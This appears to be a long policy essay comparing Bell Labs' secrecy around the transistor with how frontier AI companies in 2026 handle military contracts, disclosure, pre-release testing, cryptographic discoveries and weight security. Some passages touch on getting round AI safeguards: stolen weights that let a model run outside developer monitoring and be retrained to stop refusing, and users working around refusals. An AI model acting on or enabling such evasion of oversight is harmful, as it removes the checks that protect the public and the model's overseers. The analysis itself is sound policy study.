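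The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's technical controls soon after rejecting Anthropic's contractual ones. This is odd because OpenAI can run and update classifiers while the military is using its model, which gives it more practical power over an operation than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. Officials may have been more comfortable with OpenAI's controls because the company had accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule.

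Google kept less control than OpenAI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) compares OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms with Google's agreement to adjust its own when the government asks. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes a clause in which Google gives up any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". That clause makes the statement about unintended uses closer to advice than to a limit.

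OpenAI said it accepted because the American military needs strong models as its potential adversaries adopt AI, and because it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It asked officials to offer every company the same terms and told them that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, Google said in a statement to Reuters that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

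### What employees objected to

On 27 April 2026, the day before Google confirmed its agreement, employees sent a letter urging its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Reported counts of the signatures ranged from 560 to just over 600, probably because people were still signing. Many of the signatories worked at DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. They argued that refusing was the only way to prevent misuse, because the company could not monitor what its AI did on a secret network. Anthropic's evidence in court supports their claim about monitoring. OpenAI is trying to solve this problem by using staff with security clearances, but outsiders cannot check how well that works.

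Google signed despite the protest, which had about a seventh as many signatures as the one in 2018. The company's situation had also changed. Giving up Project Maven had meant losing one contract, but by 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply the same networks, and the government had just tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its business.

The Next Web reports that in February of that year Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. Google may see a difference between building a particular weapon and selling general access to Gemini, its main AI model. On a classified network, that difference depends on how the customer uses Gemini, and the employees feared they would not know how it was being used.

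Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI openly. Like critics of the Fort Monmouth suspensions in 1954, they were predicting an effect on other people, and it is too early to tell whether they were right.

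### Secret use and secret research

When the military uses Gemini on a secret network, the documents officers give it, the questions they ask and the answers they get are classified. Gemini itself does not become secret, so the public can still subscribe to it and Google can still publish research about how it works. Similarly, a manufacturer in the 1950s could sell the same type of transistor for hearing aids and for secret radios.

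If the Pentagon paid a company to invent a better way of training models and classified the results, the company would need permission to publish them, as Bell Labs did for its work under military contracts. None of the agreements described here is known to fund classified research of this kind. Anthropic's award was for integrating AI into the Pentagon's work, and the parts of its contract that OpenAI has published cover the use of its models and do not mention its research.

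Claude Gov falls somewhere in between, because the public cannot buy it. But its known differences from commercial Claude are in what it refuses and how Anthropic monitors it, and there is no sign that it depends on a secret scientific advance.

Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos from the public in April 2026, although government agencies had access to it. Mythos was not a classified project, and no government order is known to have required the restriction. Anthropic was limiting access to its own property, as Bell Labs did when Mervin Kelly declared the transistor "Bell Labs confidential".

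A business with $17 billion in quarterly revenue can pay for its own research, as AT&T could, and has little reason to sign a contract that would let the government classify the results.

Secrecy could still restrict the companies' research through their cleared staff. OpenAI expects its safety researchers to help improve its systems as the military uses them. If a researcher saw a model make a dangerous mistake during a classified operation, the company might be able to correct the same fault in its commercial models. But the researcher could not describe the operation to uncleared colleagues or publish it as an example for other companies to learn from.

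## What AI companies publish, withhold and show to governments first

Bell Labs kept the transistor secret for six months, showed it to the armed services a week before the press, and then publicly explained how it worked. Frontier AI companies reveal far less about how they build their models, but they publish a good deal about what the models can do and let government testers try some models before release. In 2026, two of the companies consulted American officials about how much to disclose about a discovery they had funded themselves.

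### What comes out with a new model

A company that releases a frontier model usually publishes a system card, which describes how the model performed in tests, how it behaved and what harm it might help someone do. Several companies have also published safety frameworks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that a developer uses a framework to name in advance the dangerous abilities it will test for and to set out how the results will affect release decisions.

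In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, with and without the model's help. The difference in their success rates suggests how much the model would help a real attacker. A company can publish the difference and withhold the steps, since a full account might help would-be attackers.

Most of this began voluntarily, but a California law from September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model.

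Companies say much less about how they make their models. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Three years earlier, it had disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and roughly what text it was trained on.

Companies withhold different items for different reasons. A competitor could apply a training method to its next model. A list of the training data would also help competitors, and might help copyright owners sue. Weights are the most dangerous item to lose, because whoever has them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Meta and several Chinese companies have published weights anyway, knowing they could not take them back.

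### OpenAI publishes a score

More unusually, on 22 November 2026 OpenAI released a record of how well its models had done in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Developers score this ability on text the model has not seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −log p, and the average loss is the log-perplexity:

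log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p, over N tokens.

Undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the probability is a quarter, the perplexity is 4. The formula comes from Shannon's measure of uncertainty, and Pachocki notes that training a good predictor is equivalent to training a good compressor.

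The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it.

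Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought it was more urgent that the companies agree on safety measures, and he proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for them. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the disclosure "great and rare transparency" from a closed laboratory and took it to confirm that pretraining was still improving.

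The most useful thing a competitor learns from OpenAI's scores may be that better pretraining is possible, but it has to find the method alone. News of the transistor gave RCA's Edward Herold the same kind of help in 1948, though he could soon also read how the device worked.

Outsiders can't easily check the scores either, because the test material is OpenAI's private code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the measure covers only pretraining and that companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. He doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. He calls on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures.

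Anthropic had said that it preferred tests of what models can do, though Mowshowitz complained that it had not named a specific measure. Unlike perplexity, such tests also reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and reward. If companies agreed to limit only perplexity, they might do more reinforcement learning instead.

OpenAI's own graph suggests how much that later training can matter. As Mowshowitz observes, it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from later training. Anyone judging the company by its pretraining score would have seen almost no progress.

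### Who sees a model before release

Two government bodies do much of the official testing, and companies take part voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since it opened in 2023. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under an earlier name, for access to major new models before and after release.

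The companies also decide how deep the access goes. A tester who gets only the ordinary product may ask for help with a weapon, be refused, and learn little about what information the model could provide, while users will have months to find a way around the refusal. Testers learn much more from a version with the safety filters turned down. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from 2024, inferred that the British institute had received only shallow access to that model, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its filters down or off. The inference about the institute is weak evidence, because it rests on what Anthropic did not mention.

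Nuclear weapons are a special case because Restricted Data remains secret no matter who produces it. A company can't judge whether its model's output contains a bomb secret unless it knows the secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, began testing Claude for Anthropic in 2024, and the agency and the company later built a classifier that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear technology.

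Neither the British institute nor the American centre has statutory power to stop a release, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not give anyone that power. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's directors that makes sure someone fixes the problems.

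The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The closest thing to a check on releases is the directors' committee, which is part of the company itself. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety. How much such a board could change would depend on whether it could delay a release or only comment on it.

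Officials still have influence. A company that released a model over the objections of government testers would have to explain itself if something went wrong, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed how hard an administration can press a company that displeases it. In June 1948, the officers had the same kind of influence over Bell, but much less time to use it.

### DeepMind and the 1,024-bit keys

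Cryptography is a better test of what companies do when a result might matter to national security. In RSA, a widely used system, each public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor that number can read messages sent to the key's owner and forge the owner's signature.

In early November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the computation needed to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents found more efficient ways to forge a signature and to factor keys, while keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure. Antipov (2026) writes in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that the agents reduced the computation by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes four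 billion queries. At a thousand queries a second, that would take about 46 days.

Others were already approaching keys of this size. In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number, 16 days after the previous record (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). By the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the standard factoring method, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one.

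It is unclear whether any government saw DeepMind's findings first. Google had less reason to consult one than if the findings had concerned a current standard, because the American standards agency, NIST, had told federal agencies to stop signing with 1,024-bit keys after 2013. Anyone still using such a key could switch to a longer one, and publication might persuade a few of them to do so.

### The December disclosure

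Anthropic and OpenAI handled a more serious discovery differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but they named no algorithm and would not publish their methods or the exact dates.

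By then the news had been leaking for a week. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer had shared a link to a forthcoming statement by a review group of 21 cryptography experts. Elon Musk said he was hearing that an AI laboratory might have cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and on 30 November Germany's federal cybersecurity agency confirmed it was examining such claims.

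Also on 30 November, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It published papers on that work. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers thought the attack impractical. The companies later said that the withheld weaknesses were unrelated to those papers. Anthropic was therefore willing to publish an attack they considered impractical, but confirmed within the same week that it was withholding another.

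The government spoke first about the withheld findings. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It also told them to remove several methods not approved for government use, some of which websites commonly use.

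The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in that separate notice, and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two announcements. The announcements may have been about different risks. A spy can record an encrypted message today and read it years later, once a practical attack exists. This is a serious problem for a military secret that must be kept for decades, and a much smaller one for most card payments.

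The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid but not an immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

### The question Bell did not ask

Bell's managers told military officers when they would announce the transistor but avoided asking for permission. Anthropic and OpenAI said that they reported their findings promptly and had consulted closely with the government "on what to disclose and when". They did not mention an order or any need for permission. Even so, they had asked officials about disclosure, which Bell had avoided doing, and had given them much longer to answer than the week Bell allowed.

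Differences between the two discoveries explain some of this. Bell had a product to sell and nothing to gain from hiding it once it had applied for a patent. A company can't legally sell a flaw in everyone's encryption. Researchers who find a flaw commonly tell those who can repair it before they tell the public, and here that included the NSA because it sets the rules for the government's most sensitive networks.

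Claude Shannon's cipher theory was useful both to codemakers, who learned from it what to build, and to codebreakers, who learned what was possible. The withheld findings seem more useful to attackers than to defenders. The best argument for keeping the method secret is that only an attacker needs it, since a defender can switch to the new standards without knowing the details, as the companies themselves planned to do by the middle of 2027.

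Disclosing only a little also caused problems. Cryptocurrency prices plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared, and Caputo and colleagues report that even experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was. Someone whose system relied on a particular algorithm could not find out whether that algorithm was weak. The Rupture Brief argues that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming private to two companies and the officials they consult. That is true of the details, but the government had told everyone what to do about the weaknesses.

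The secret is also unlikely to last long. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months of each other, much as physicists near Paris built their own version of the transistor in 1948. The companies drew the same conclusion, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs". If another laboratory is close behind, secrecy mainly gives people time to change their encryption.

Unlike Bell, an AI company has to do more than keep a report of a weakness secret, because the model that found the weakness could probably find it again for somebody else. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

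### Could the government have ordered secrecy?

Suppose the companies had wanted to publish the method and the NSA had objected. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. Research a company has paid for itself does not normally qualify. Officials can classify their own analysis of a report a company sends them, and perhaps their copy of the report, as they did with Shockley and Fisk's work on reactors, but it is much less clear that they could stop the company from publishing the original.

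Patent applications have become a weaker means for the government to review and restrict new technology. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 still lets the government suppress an application. Bell had to describe the transistor to a government office in February 1948 because it wanted a patent. An AI company that protects its training method as a trade secret has no reason to file an application, so officials may have no document to review.

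Export controls cover some of what AI companies hold. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required companies to obtain a licence before sending the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, days before companies would have had to comply. Such a rule could restrict the export of weights, but it would not make them secret within the United States.

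Nuclear information is still the main exception. On a plain reading of the Atomic Energy Act, a better bomb design produced by an AI model would be Restricted Data, even if a private customer had requested it on a private computer. Congress could create a similar category for AI research, but it would have to define what the category covers. That would be harder for training methods that overlap with ordinary software than it was for plutonium. The courts have never settled how far even the nuclear category extends.

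President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, but it did not fill this gap, because a president cannot give a task force powers over private research that the law does not provide. When Anthropic and OpenAI published their statement, the task force's chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, issued another, calling it critical that the companies act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". He was relying on the companies' promise, much as the government had relied on AT&T's cooperation before the war.

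### Should the government run the project itself?

Officials can classify research done for the government, so a government-run AI project would immediately change the legal position on secrecy. Several proposals would have this effect. In November 2024, for example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

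Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something similar that June in *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI companies were nowhere near able to protect their weights or training methods from Chinese intelligence, and that the government would have to step in as the stakes became obvious. He presented Szilard's efforts to keep nuclear chain-reaction research out of the journals as a lesson for AI laboratories. He suggested that the government might work with AI companies much as the Defense Department works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not expect civil servants to train the models.

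In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rejected the Manhattan Project as a model for an AI project. They argued that a rival state would try to stop the United States from building a decisive weapon, perhaps by sabotaging the project or attacking its data centres. The Manhattan Project could stay hidden in remote towns, but satellites can see the enormous data centres and power supplies that an AI project would need.

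In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* that merging the companies' efforts could reduce racing between them, but would also remove the competitors and customers who limit what any one company can do. They tentatively concluded that this concentration of power was a bigger danger than racing.

The history of the nuclear laboratories supports arguments both for and against a government-run AI project. Companies such as DuPont and AT&T provided managers the government did not have, so a government-run project would not have to start again with new staff. Security would probably improve, though spies did get into Los Alamos. But security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers who now work at AI companies. A mistake inside a secret project could also stay hidden from the people it harmed,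 as the release of radioactive iodine at Hanford did for 36 years.

The December disclosure weakens one argument for a government takeover, that companies would withhold information from officials. The companies reported a dangerous result without being forced to. But this is a single case, and they had no obvious profit to gain by staying silent. A government might learn much less about a discovery that gave one company a large lead over the others.

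### Bell Labs and the AI companies, point by point

Writers on AI policy compare AI companies with the Manhattan Project more often than with Bell Labs. Bell is the closer match in ownership, because it was a private company that could decide to announce its own work, whereas the Manhattan Project was run by the government. In other respects, Bell resembles the AI companies only partly.

| | Bell Labs, 1948 to 1956 | Frontier AI companies, 2026 |
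|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Telephone revenue, plus military contracts from 1949 | Mainly customers and investors |
| Market | Near-monopoly | Several direct competitors |
| Who wants secrecy | The company until it files for a patent, then some officers | The companies themselves, and governments for some findings |
| Duty to license | All patents, from 1956 | No general duty |
| What a thief would want | Manufacturing know-how | Weights and training methods |

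The comparison is strongest on funding. Like AT&T in 1947, the leading AI companies did not need military contracts to pay for their main inventions, so the government had no contract clause it could use to keep those inventions secret. No frontier AI company is known to depend on the government as heavily as Bell's transistor programme later did. If one became that dependent, officials would have more say over what it published.

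The comparison is weakest on competition. AT&T could teach its rivals to make transistors because they could not take its telephone customers, and it expected to buy or borrow their improvements. In 1952, Bell's engineers spent eight days showing visitors around their furnaces. An AI company that explained its training method would be helping firms that sell almost the same product to the same people. Pachocki needed a paragraph to justify publishing one set of scores.

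Competition has also changed who wants secrecy. In 1948 officials had reason to worry that a private company would say too much. Today's companies already want to keep their weights and methods from everyone, so officials who want the same seldom need to order it. Governments have a harder time finding out what the companies know. Testing before release helps only partly, because a company may use a model internally long before it is ready for customers. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, found the weaknesses in cryptography with models they had not released.

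Whether AI companies must license their methods depends more on law than on technology, and Congress or a court could change the rules. AT&T opened its patents partly because the Justice Department was trying to break it up. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, so courts still use such remedies, but the order did not cover the weights of an AI model. A patent licence would be worth less now than in 1956 because the most valuable methods are not in patents. A judge would have to order a company to teach them, and Bell's licensees found that even willing teachers left out important details.

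The last difference matters most for theft. Soviet engineers who obtained an American chip still had to work out how to manufacture it, often without the necessary materials and machines. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over two hours. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2024) lists 38 ways an attacker might steal the weights and describes five levels of protection, the highest intended to withstand the most capable states.

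The thief would still need many advanced processors to run the model for more than a few users, and would not have learned how to train its successor. Several companies release stronger models every few months, so the stolen file would soon be out of date. The training method would stay useful for longer, and parts of it may be short enough for an engineer to remember and explain to a new employer. Safeguards on files would not prevent this. Texas Instruments got much of what it needed to know about growing crystals by hiring Gordon Teal.
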